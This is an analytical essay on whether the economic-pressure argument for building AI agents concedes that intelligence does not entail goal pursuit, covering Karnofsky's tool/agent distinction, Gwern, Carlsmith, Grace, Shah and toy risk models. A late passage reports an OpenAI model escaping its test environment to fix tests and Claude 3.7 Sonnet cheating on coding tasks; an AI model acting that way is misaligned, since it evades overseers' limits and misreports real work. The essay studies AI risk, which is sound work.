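# Does the argument from economic pressure concede that intelligence does not imply agency?

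## What is the reply from economic pressure, and what does it answer?

The economic-pressure reply is an argument in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Those who think it could usually describe somebody building a machine far more capable than any human, which then pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want, so well that nobody can stop it. Critics have long doubted that the machine would pursue a goal. A route planner finds better routes than most taxi drivers but isn't trying to get anywhere, and they see no reason to expect a vastly better planner to be different. Some critics add that the risk argument assumes the pursuit of goals by writing it into the definition of intelligence. This charge is the definitional objection. The economic-pressure reply to it is that people will build and use AI agents because agents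 are profitable, whatever the word "intelligence" means.

An agent, here, is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Agency comes in degrees. A program that books a whole holiday after one request has more of it than one that asks its user to confirm each purchase. A system is "goal-directed" if it selects actions because they lead to some outcome, and keeps doing so in new situations.

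### Two definitions of intelligence

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six candidate definitions and complained that no existing definition is widely accepted. Two of the six matter for this dispute because defining intelligence as reward maximisation implies agency, while defining it as predictive ability does not.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to give the risk argument its modern form, used "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would bring about a given result. A system could be very skilled in this sense and have no goal of its own. It could work out the steps to a result that someone gives it, and then stop.

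Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are both about agents, so they leave open whether a highly intelligent system has to be an agent. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on one beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in existence.

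The other definition comes from two computer scientists, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took a number of informal definitions by experts, extracted their common features and turned the result into a formula. Their companion survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), has the version in words: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

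$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An agent scores highly by collecting a lot of reward in many environments.

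This formula represents goals as reward. The two included goals because, as they argued in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the intelligence of an agent without any objective would have no observable consequences. This is a real difficulty, and Chen, who favours prediction as the core of intelligence, met it too, starting from prediction. Predictive ability alone does not explain how a mind's predictions connect with its behaviour, so he added a second ingredient, the ability to benefit from those predictions.

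Now loosen Legg and Hutter's wording a little, which is easily done in conversation, and an argument for goal-pursuing machines falls out in three lines:

1. To be intelligent is to pursue goals successfully.
2. People will build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
3. So people will build machines that pursue goals far more successfully than people do.

The argument needs no separate premise that engineers would give the machine goals, that training would produce them, or that customers would ask for them, because the definition of intelligence in line 1 already includes having goals. If line 1 uses Bostrom's definition instead, line 3 is only the claim that people will build machines that predict and plan far better than people do. Concluding that such a machine has goals requires another premise, which has to be defended.

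Legg and Hutter's formula is less loaded than line 1. They wanted a measure that would cover chatbots, classification systems and prediction algorithms as well as dogs and robots. A weather-forecasting program fits the formula if its forecasts count as its actions and their accuracy as its reward. But being an "agent" in this sense requires very little, and it gives nobody reason to fear the forecaster. The most precise form of the definitional objection is that the formula's weak reading of "pursue goals" is true and harmless, while the frightening conclusion depends on a stronger reading that needs an argument.

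This complaint is often confused with a related one about the meaning of "intelligence". *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) sets out the case, made by the philosophers Müller and Cannon, that the standard risk argument changes the meaning of the word partway through. On their reading, one premise concerns general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's later book, similarly counts three conceptions of intelligence in it. A risk theorist could resolve these ambiguities by choosing one meaning and keeping to it, but would still have to explain where the machine's goals come from.

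### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known demand for that account. In May 2012 he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012), a long critique of a small organisation, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that worked on making powerful AI safe. The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and conceded that its complaints, including the one about "tool" AI, were either correct or not yet clearly answered in the Institute's writing.

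A reader reposted that complaint separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which explicitly includes the definitional objection. People at the Institute had often referred Karnofsky to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro on the goals that an advanced AI would probably have. Omohundro writes in the introduction that calling a system an artificial intelligence means that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Karnofsky objected that this definition of AI already contained the premise in dispute.

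His counterexample was Google Maps. It is far better than he is at planning routes. It considers many of them, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. If he dislikes the result he changes the settings or ignores it. Nothing in the program gives it a reason to trick him into taking the route. He then generalised the example by writing out, in words, the instructions that two kinds of program follow:

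- **Tool:** (1) calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data; (2) summarise the calculation for the user, with the recommended action, its likely effects and the best alternatives.
- **Agent:** (1) calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data; (2) execute that action.

Step 1 is the same in both programs, and it contains all the intelligence, in Bostrom's sense of predicting and planning. The two programs could therefore be equally intelligent and differ only in whether a person decides what to do with the answer. Karnofsky concluded that wherever programmers can isolate step 1, they can choose which step 2 to write. He also thought it was a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" something, since neither step, nor the two together, instructs it to maximise anything. He thought a very general AI run as a tool could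 be extremely useful and much safer than the same AI run as an agent.

Two parts of this argument are weaker than the rest. The first is its reliance on step 1 being separable, which he supported by pointing to the software of his day, where programmers wrote the steps themselves. He allowed that some routes to general AI, such as copying a human brain without understanding it, might rule out a tool mode. The second is his claim that a tool was not only possible but ought to be the default picture of how general AI would work, because practically all existing software could run that way and usually did. That is a forecast about what people will build, and a critic can accept the distinction between tools and agents and still think the forecast is wrong. The economic-pressure reply challenges this forecast.

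### How the reply took shape

The Institute's original answer was a claim about thinking itself, and did not depend on markets, firms or rivals. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, considered an AI that only answers questions and replied, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, that even such a system "needs goals in order to decide how to think". On this view, gathering knowledge and picking a good answer out of an immense space of possible ones takes a powerful optimisation process, and such a process has to aim at something.

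Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed competition a year before the critique, while arguing about tools by email for several weeks. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype, took the Institute's side. Karnofsky remarked that connecting Google Maps to a car so that it could drive was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". On 25 May Tallinn asked him to imagine several groups, each running a super-intelligent version of Google Maps. He suggested that each group would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make its own system the most powerful, partly by cutting the time the system spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed the next day but said this did not seem very relevant. He expected that the first reckless group to switch on such a system would win outright by asking it for superweapons, and he thought that letting the system act by itself was the last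 thing such a group would want.

By late June Karnofsky had told Tallinn that their disagreement was less about computer science than about philosophy and social science, including the question of "how would people likely use a particular sort of AI". Tallinn saw little value in analysing the disagreement further, and attributed it to their different estimates of how likely the tool scenario was. But Karnofsky had noticed that once Tallinn appealed to pressure on rival groups, they were arguing about how people behave.

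The 2012 critique discusses this reply in a short paragraph labelled "Race for power". Some people had told Karnofsky that teams would choose to build agents in order to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. Even if so, he wrote, the argument "has very different implications from SI's view". He thought that anyone who unleashed an agent for that reason would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of how to make the agent friendly. The right response, in his view, would be security measures that keep people from launching unsafe agents. Karnofsky was the first to put the economic-pressure reply into print as a reply, and he thought it was a different argument that called for a different remedy.

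In the comments on the repost, one reader argued that agency "has strong incentives due to real world advantages such as speed and capability", gave examples including automatic cars, high-frequency trading, autopilots and guided missiles, and predicted that tools would not stay mere tools for long. Another called agent AI inevitable because human beings make whatever they find they can make. Somebody questioned this, since nobody, as far as anyone knows, has built a cobalt bomb. The commenter who had called agent AI inevitable admitted to a habit of overgeneralising. The sceptic granted that the comparison was imperfect, because a cobalt bomb takes huge infrastructure and political will, while an agent might take only know-how once computers are powerful enough. The exchange distinguished having an incentive to build something from being certain that somebody will build it.

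Yudkowsky's own answer appeared later that year, and people sometimes remember it as the economic-pressure reply. It mostly isn't. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, made four points:

- Building a safe planning tool would call for nearly the same skills and insights as building a safe agent.
- The tool has traps of its own.
- Tool AI was not so obvious an idea that the Institute's silence about it amounted to negligence.
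- The world needs full-time specialists in these questions.

The point about traps is the most damaging to Karnofsky's scheme because it targets step 2. A programmer has to turn a harmless-sounding instruction like "Summarise this for the user" into something a machine can compute, such as choosing the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts. The system then selects its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and ends his life. The report was accurate, and the patient's death ended the disease at no cost.

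Yudkowsky does make the economic point when he discusses whether tool AI was an obvious idea. Karnofsky had argued that advising people is the natural course for software. Yudkowsky replied with counterexamples: a computer does not ask permission before it reallocates memory, a car does not suggest a change in the fuel mix, factory robots do not advise, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that consulting a human is a special case, because human advice more often than not costs too much or adds too little to be worth including. He added that AI programmers were keener on self-driving cars than on "just" doing Google Maps. This is essentially the economic-pressure reply, though he did not call it that. But he used it only to excuse the Institute for not having discussed tools, not to explain why powerful AI would be dangerous, and the rest of his case does not depend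 on it.

A few years later, the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the argument standard with his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would beat tools because they would be worth more in the marketplace and better at learning and inference. He introduced the economic reason as the one "most commonly pointed out", so it was already familiar, but he added a detailed case for it and a slogan. He wrote that autonomous agents are "what we and the free market want", and that regulation or fear of disaster might slow their adoption but would not remove the pressure.

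Gwern also used Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, against him. Google presumably runs constant experiments on users to increase how much they use the product. Millions of drivers follow its directions, their driving changes the traffic, and the changed traffic flows back into the system as data. He suggested that, seen from outside, a product designed as a tool has evolved into an agent through its commercial setting. The label is open to dispute, because the "agent" here seems to be Google and its software together, with many employees in the loop. But if he is even partly right, a firm can end up running something agent-like without any programmer having written "execute that action".

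The considerations in this argument, from Tallinn's rival groups to Gwern's free market, all concern what people will pay for or do to stay ahead of one another, not what intelligence is. On this account, the brilliant planner could have remained a tool, and it becomes an agent because somebody finds it worthwhile to make it one. If the reply is right, does the claim that intelligence brings the pursuit of goals with it still hold?

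## Does the reply concede that intelligence does not imply agency?

The economic-pressure reply predicts that people will build AI agents because agents are profitable. That could happen whether every highly intelligent system has to pursue goals or none does until an engineer gives it one, so people who make the reply don't logically have to concede anything about whether intelligence implies agency. But the reply supports a weaker conclusion than the claim that intelligence implies agency would, and how much they lose by that depends on what they believed before they made it.

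### What an "even if" commits a proponent to

Karnofsky's objection that Omohundro had put goals into the definition of AI showed that the definition gave no reason to think a superintelligent machine must have goals. It did not show that such a machine could do without them. A proponent can therefore reply with a different reason to expect goals, such as the claim that agents are profitable, without conceding that intelligence does not imply agency. A lawyer can similarly argue that her client was never in the building and that, even if he was, he acted in self-defence, without withdrawing the alibi. But a jury that hears only about self-defence is likely to doubt the alibi, and a reader who hears only the economic argument may likewise doubt that intelligence implies agency.

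A proponent who replies with the argument from economic pressure may still believe that intelligence implies having goals, and may be granting the opposite only for the sake of argument. She may have once believed it and given it up, perhaps because the objection persuaded her. Or she may never have believed it, in which case the objection never applied to her view.

If the proponent granted only for the sake of argument that intelligence does not imply agency, a critic who refutes the economic argument still has to answer the claim that it does. If she has dropped that claim or never held it, her case rests mainly on the economic argument, with whatever support she can get from claims about how training works. A critic who could show that firms would be content with tools would then have removed her main reason for expecting agents.

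Moving from the definitional argument to the economic one also weakens her conclusion from "a superintelligent machine will pursue goals" to something like "people will probably build some superintelligent machines that pursue goals". She has to be careful, because it is easy to defend the second claim when challenged and then go back to using the first.

### Who held that intelligence brings goals with it?

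Bostrom seems never to have held that intelligence implies agency, at least in his 2012 paper, where his definition of intelligence does not include goals. He gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, and in two of them the goals come from outside the intelligence. Designers may have succeeded in engineering a particular goal into the machine, or somebody may have made it by copying a human brain, in which case it might inherit human motives. In the third, instrumental convergence, he assumes the machine already has a final goal and asks what steps would serve it.

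Bostrom also mentions David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action requires a desire as well. He says this view can support the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. A reader who accepts Hume's view can argue that intelligence does not imply agency, since a machine with excellent beliefs but no desires would not act.

Still, readers understandably came away with the other impression. Bostrom asks them to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. He doesn't argue that a brilliant planner with no final goal is impossible, but no point on the graph represents one.

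*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* is useful here because it is critical of Bostrom's later book. It finds three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of general cognitive effectiveness, and skill at prediction and planning. None of them equates intelligence with pursuing goals. The first comes nearest, because running a business is one of the cognitive tasks that humans perform.

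Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one of the most careful statements of the risk argument, explicitly avoids building agency into the definition of intelligence. Carlsmith uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he adds in a footnote that he does not have in mind a broader notion such as "achieving objectives". He treats agency as a separate property, which a system has, roughly, if it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. He says that a language model that writes an excellent business plan when prompted doesn't qualify unless it produces the plan in order to promote objectives of its own.

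The second of Carlsmith's six premises is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and an understanding of how power works in the world. This is the economic-pressure reply, and he gives it its own probability. Before defending it, he lists reasons to doubt it. Tasks such as translating languages or classifying proteins don't seem to need a planning agent, specialised systems may do better at many jobs, and the dangers of agents might push developers towards other designs. He allows that agentic systems of the kind he fears may turn out not to be very important, which he could not consistently do if he took intelligence to be the pursuit of goals.

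Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the standard case for existential risk in order to pick holes in it. The first step of her outline is that if people build superhuman AI systems, any given system "is likely to be 'goal-directed'". She lists three reasons that proponents give:

1. Goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, for example economically.
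2. Training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended.
3. "Coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more.

The order may mean nothing, but a well-informed sceptic looking for weak points listed economic value first and did not mention the version that rests on a definition of intelligence.

Other people, including Omohundro and Yudkowsky, did hold something like the view that intelligence implies agency. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2019 that the work on AI risk he first encountered assumed throughout, often implicitly, that a superintelligent agent must maximise some utility function (a score for every possible outcome) over the long term. Shah accepted this and began his career working on how to give the machine the right utility function, but he later gave up the assumption that it must have one.

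Carlsmith reports that several writers, among them Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, have said that the arguments for AI risk "shifted" or "drifted" over the years. He sees some of this in places, but says that the basic argument has stayed the same for him and for others he knows. It is therefore fair to call the economic reply a retreat for someone who learned the subject as Shah did, but not for Carlsmith, since his basic argument hasn't changed.

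By 2024 academic philosophers were treating the matter as open. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that orthogonality and instrumental convergence both assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind, which they think may deserve further scrutiny. They cite Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are useful for complex tasks, so designers might build them on purpose or training might produce them unintentionally. But they also cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. They advise readers to take the arguments in their review as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

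### What changes when economics carries the argument alone

Suppose that a proponent drops the entailment altogether and keeps only the claim about what people will build. Her argument changes in five respects.

| | If intelligence entails pursuing goals | If people build agents because agents pay |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the claim | Necessary | More or less probable |
| What it covers | Any sufficiently intelligent system | Some systems, where agency is worth having |
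| Where the goals come from | The nature of the machine | The choices of builders and buyers |
| How to find out | Analysis of concepts | Economics and the study of firms |
| What policy can do | Nothing, short of preventing such machines | Something, if rules can alter the choices |

A lot of confusion in this debate comes from using the wrong sort of evidence. One highly intelligent system without goals would refute the claim that all such systems have them, which is why it seemed so important whether Google Maps was a fair example. But that system wouldn't count against a forecast that firms will mostly sell agents. A complete catalogue of the agents on sale today would support the forecast, but it wouldn't show that intelligence implies agency, because people may have made those agents by adding goals to something that had none.

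Once the argument rests on economic pressure instead of necessity, the strength of that pressure matters. Grace observes that the forces pushing towards goal-directed systems are presumably finite, and that there is some level of goal-directedness below which a disaster would not happen. Nobody has measured the strength of these forces or found that level. She therefore thinks it unclear whether the forces will cause a disaster within any particular time. She also doubts that firms want relentless agents, as opposed to what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which reliably bring about a result without searching for ever new ways to do so.

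Moving from "any" to "some" does little to weaken the proponent's argument, because Carlsmith needs only some of the deployed systems to seek power in unintended ways for his later premises to apply. It does affect how people might manage the risk. If agency is something that people add to certain systems, there will also be many capable systems without it, and he expects that these may help people manage the risk from the agents. If intelligence implied agency, there would be no such helpers, since any system intelligent enough to be much use would have goals of its own.

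Tracing the goals to people's choices also exposes a gap that the definition had hidden. People have goals and want help with them, so it seems natural that they would build machines that have goals too. Shah pointed out that this argument shows only that the person and the machine together must be directed at something, and that the machine by itself need not be. He imagined a person who decides each morning what an AI system should do that day, and a system that plans only that day's work. He didn't claim that this was safe, and thought that very powerful planning over a single day probably wasn't. He also accepted that once the machine is much more intelligent than the person, it is probably best to hand over most or all of the decisions. So a proponent has to add that keeping the human's share of the work will cost more than it is worth.

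### "Not set in stone"

Shah stated this consequence more exactly than anyone else in the debate, while discussing the coherence arguments on Grace's list. These arguments start from examples of inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the same fruit and less money. Theorists have shown that an agent avoids this sort of exploitation only if it behaves as though it were maximising an expected score over outcomes. One might then argue that a superintelligence would not let itself be exploited, so it must be a maximiser and must therefore pursue a goal. This is the most serious attempt to derive goals from intelligence without including them in its definition.

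Shah answered that the coherence arguments apply to something that already has preferences. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching through the alternatives and scoring their consequences. Such a system does what it was programmed to do without having a goal, and he held that this remains possible when the system is intelligent. Saying that the system must be maximising *some* utility function doesn't answer this, because even a rock perfectly maximises a function that gives the highest score to whatever the rock does. On this reading, "it maximises utility" is true of everything and is no reason for alarm, much like the weak reading of "pursues goals" in Legg and Hutter's formula.

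After rejecting the entailment, he still thought it quite likely that a superintelligent system would be goal-directed by default, because of arguments from economic efficiency. But he said this was "not set in stone", whereas it would be if the coherence arguments had shown that goal-directed behaviour was unavoidable. It was therefore natural to look for other designs that would still deliver the economic benefits.

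He had already explained the reasoning earlier in the same series of posts. Suppose someone accepts the economic case for goal-directed systems and believes that they lead to catastrophe by default, but denies that superintelligence requires them. She could look for systems that can do what goal-directed agents do without being goal-directed, or she could explain the danger to AI researchers so that they don't build goal-directed systems. If superintelligence did require goals, both projects would be a waste of time, and she would have to put all her effort into giving the machine good goals.

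All this shows only that a useful superintelligence without goals has not been ruled out. Shah said he was not claiming to know how to build one, only that nobody knew enough to reject the possibility. He also admitted that searching for whatever leads to a good outcome is one of the few known ways for machines to exceed human performance. He cited a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a case of goal-directed play finding something people may not have thought of. One reader told him that he was about equally pessimistic about both approaches, since goal-directed agents had advantages that might be hard to match with the alternatives.

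Shah replied in part that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less economically efficient for that reason, so the alternatives have a lower bar to meet. He allowed that people might build the dangerous system anyway, because they underestimated the chance or were racing each other, but he hoped to convince everyone who mattered. That hope makes sense only if he thought the outcome depended on what people believe and choose.

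### Pressure is one thing and the outcome another

Gwern's slogan about what "we and the free market want" gives his essay the tone of the opposite view, but his claim leaves a good deal of room for AI that isn't an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several obstacles to autonomous systems: legal regulation, odd local circumstances, fear of rare disasters, and worry about failures that strike many machines at once, as when someone hacks a fleet of drones. He says these "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

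Gwern wrote "stop", so his account allows for a permanent pressure towards agents in a world that doesn't adopt them. People are always tempted to smuggle cigarettes, but governments still collect tobacco duty by keeping customs officers at work. Gwern calls reliance on tool AI a "highly unstable equilibrium", because anyone who breaks ranks and uses agents will outcompete those who don't, which gives the others a reason to follow. If he is right, a rule against agents would need enforcing for as long as it lasted. That would be a heavy burden, but not an impossible one. His forecast also has an exception, since he expects people to prefer agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse. A large enough fine, or strict liability for damage, could make an agent considerably worse to own. He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. If that is true, a rule in favour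 of tools would give up more than the market argument suggests.

People who repeat the argument tend to drop the proviso. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, carefully define agency by observable behaviour, as consistently steering outcomes towards a target despite obstacles, and do not try to derive it from intelligence. They repeat Gwern's examples of what people really want, such as a machine that spits out cash instead of excellent advice on shares, but leave out his sentence about regulation. They conclude that "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice" drive the transition from tools to agents.

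Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because economic incentives work by giving people reasons to make deliberate choices. Somebody at each company decides to build the agent and signs off the launch. A better reading of the phrase is that if every firm has to follow its rivals, each firm makes a choice but nobody chooses the overall result, just as no driver chooses a traffic jam. That may well be true of AI agents. But governments regulate exactly this kind of result, so on this reading "inexorable" describes the position of a single firm and implies little about what a government, or several together, could do. Grey and Segerie themselves call for "unprecedented coordination" in the face of AI risks, which would be odd if they thought economic forces were beyond anyone's control.

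In the same passage, they also claim that tools evolve towards agency because complex real-world tasks fundamentally require a system to optimise autonomously under uncertainty. This is closer to the old claim that intelligence entails agency than to an economic argument. Whether it is true depends on how one words the task. Increasing customer satisfaction requires action, but a system could work out *how* to increase it and stop there. If we measure capability only by tasks that require action, the most capable machines will all be agents, because the test makes agency part of the definition of capability.

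### Can a strong forecast do the work of a necessity?

A person deciding whether to worry has little reason to care whether agents are certain or only very likely. In an argument like Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of its premises, replacing a certainty with 0.8 reduces the final probability by a fifth. That matters, but it is unlikely to reassure someone who was already alarmed. The difference matters more when the same person is deciding what to do.

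An illustration with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Let $d$ be someone's credence that intelligence entails goal pursuit. Let $m$ be the chance that people build goal-pursuing agents if it doesn't. Suppose, too, that people do build highly intelligent machines of some kind. Then the chance that some of these machines pursue goals is

$$d + (1-d)\,m$$

The first term covers the case where intelligence implies agency and goals come automatically, and the second covers the case where it doesn't and people add the goals themselves. With $d = 0.3$ and $m = 0.8$, the total is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$.

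If a government restricted agentic AI enough to cut $m$ from 0.8 to 0.3, the total would fall to $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$. If $d = 1$, the total is 1 with or without the restriction. The table gives the same calculation for four people who agree about markets but disagree about intelligence.

| Credence in the entailment ($d$) | Total without the restriction | Total with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
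| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Without a restriction, all four people expect goal-pursuing machines, with probabilities between 0.80 and 1, so any of them could say "it makes no difference, we'll get agents anyway". But the person in the top row thinks the restriction would remove more than half the chance, while the one in the bottom row thinks it useless. The reduction is always $(1-d)$ times the cut in $m$, so the less someone believes in the entailment, the more she should expect from a policy that works. A proponent who says the definition doesn't matter is therefore wrong about the policy, even though the definition makes little difference to the forecast.

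The model is crude in ways that affect the policy question. It assumes that the restriction works, which is a separate and difficult matter. It also covers only whether goal-pursuing machines exist, not what they can do. Someone with $d = 1$ might still want to keep such machines away from bank accounts and power stations, because a goal-pursuer with no access does less harm than one with plenty. But she can't consistently expect to get highly intelligent systems without goals, so if she wants no goal-pursuing machines, she has to stop people from building highly intelligent ones.

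The number $m$ also combines different ways of arriving at an agent, and some proponents rely on more than one. For example, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a 2025 page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from both training and business. On training, it says that engineers can't make their AIs docile tools just by wishing it, and that AIs "tend to get more driven" and behave more like agents as they learn to be more effective. Its evidence includes an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming problems although neither the users nor the engineers wanted it to. On business, it says that the labs are trying to make AIs agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. It quotes the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, who predicted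 in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year.

Neither part derives goals from the meaning of a word. Both are contingent claims, and in that respect the page belongs with Carlsmith's argument rather than with Omohundro's definition. They differ in what a law could do about them. Let $b$ be the chance that firms build agents on purpose, and $t$ the chance that training produces them when nobody asked. If the two are independent,

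$$m = 1 - (1-b)(1-t)$$

With $b = 0.6$ and $t = 0.5$, $m$ is again 0.8. A restriction that stopped every deliberate attempt to build agents would set $b$ to zero but leave $m$ at 0.5, so $m$ could not be cut to 0.3. For the person with $d = 0.3$, the total would fall only from 0.86 to 0.65. For someone who expects agents purely for business reasons, $t = 0$, so the same restriction would reduce $m$ to zero.

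The two routes are probably not independent, though, as evidence from *If Anyone Builds It* suggests. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in "agentic coding environments", that is, while working as the kind of product customers were paying for. A critic can say that this shows what happens when a firm trains and sells a system to complete jobs by itself, and tells us little about a system that nobody meant to act. If so, a firm with no agents to sell would have less reason to train its models this way, and a restriction that lowered $b$ would also lower $t$. But the restriction would not lower $t$ if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that drive comes with effectiveness of any kind.

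## Why would competition favour agents over tools?

Firms are more likely to build agents on purpose if they would gain more from them than from employing a person with a good tool. In the economic half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that a person in the process slows it down, makes mistakes and costs money, and that customers want only the result. His separate argument that agents also learn better would hold even without a market.

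### The slowest step

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a whole process gains when they speed up one part of it. Suppose that human steps take a share $h$ of the total time, and that AI does everything else $s$ times as fast as before. The speed-up of the whole process is

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, $h$ is 0.5. As $s$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and $S$ approaches 2, so even a computer a million times faster would let the firm trade at most twice as fast.

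Now let the AI take over the human steps as well, at the same $s$. The whole process runs $s$ times as fast, which beats the supervised version by a factor of $hs + (1-h)$. With $h = 0.5$:

| AI's speed-up on its steps ($s$) | Whole process, human kept | Whole process, human removed | Gain from removing the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 100 | 50.5 |

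The overseer works at the same pace in every row, but the firm loses more by keeping her as the AI gets faster. Even if she does only 1% of the work, removing her at $s = 100$ nearly doubles the speed. Gwern concludes that a firm may replace a person with an AI that is worse in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

This arithmetic assumes that the steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives a similar example in which a tool that writes candidate designs 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, because writing took just a fifth of the time. But it adds that a team can finish sooner by overlapping the checking with the writing, even if the total work stays the same. A person who watches while the machine carries on, and can stop it, adds little delay. Tool AI can't overlap the steps in this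 way, since it waits for a person to act on its answer. So the argument favours agents over tools, but it doesn't show that firms must leave the agents unsupervised.

The argument also assumes that speed is what matters. High-frequency traders compete mostly on speed, but a hospital that buys a scanner once in ten years gains very little from choosing it in a second. Speed also adds risk. Gwern is not surprised by the losses at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned in 2012. No firm in that business could stay profitable with many humans in the loop, so people struggled to find the fault and intervene before the losses mounted. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that automated trading probably worsened the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Traders did not go back to approving each order by hand after either event.

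### When the reviewer makes things worse

People usually defend the human step by saying that a person catches mistakes, but a person also makes them. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which several decision-makers handle the same decision in turn. Each has a ratio, the probability of correcting an existing error divided by the probability of introducing a new one, and those with higher ratios should decide later. At present a human would probably decide last, but Hadfield and Koh don't think this is inevitable.

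An example with invented numbers shows how the order can flip. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's mistakes and spoils one in a hundred of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, her review cuts the error rate to 5.9%. If it is wrong 1% of the time, her review raises the rate to about 1.5%. Her review does more harm than good once the AI's error rate drops below about 2%, even though her skill hasn't changed. Gwern also expects people who mostly accept a machine's answers to lose the skill of judging them. If her catch rate fell from a half to a tenth, that threshold would rise to about 9%.

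His evidence is the history of chess played by teams of humans and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who were not grandmasters let the program do most of the playing and picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, he says, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large tournaments of this kind between 2005 and 2008, so the change happened within a few years.

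In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use any program they like, people stayed useful for longer. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by the 32nd world champion, Jon Edwards, describes the end of that period. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move that both people and machines had missed. After programs based on neural networks arrived, he took the world title with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator, one win came from a blunder that was probably a clerical slip in entering a move, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding games like these, only one of the remaining 120 in the final was decisive. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by November 2025 about 98% of games in many tournaments were draws, and that organisers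 were about to test a new scoring system to separate the players.

This supports Gwern on the main point, that a person's contribution can fall almost to zero, but it qualifies his claim that the person becomes a handicap. With days for each move, a human who mostly agrees with the program seems to do little damage, apart from occasionally entering a move wrongly.

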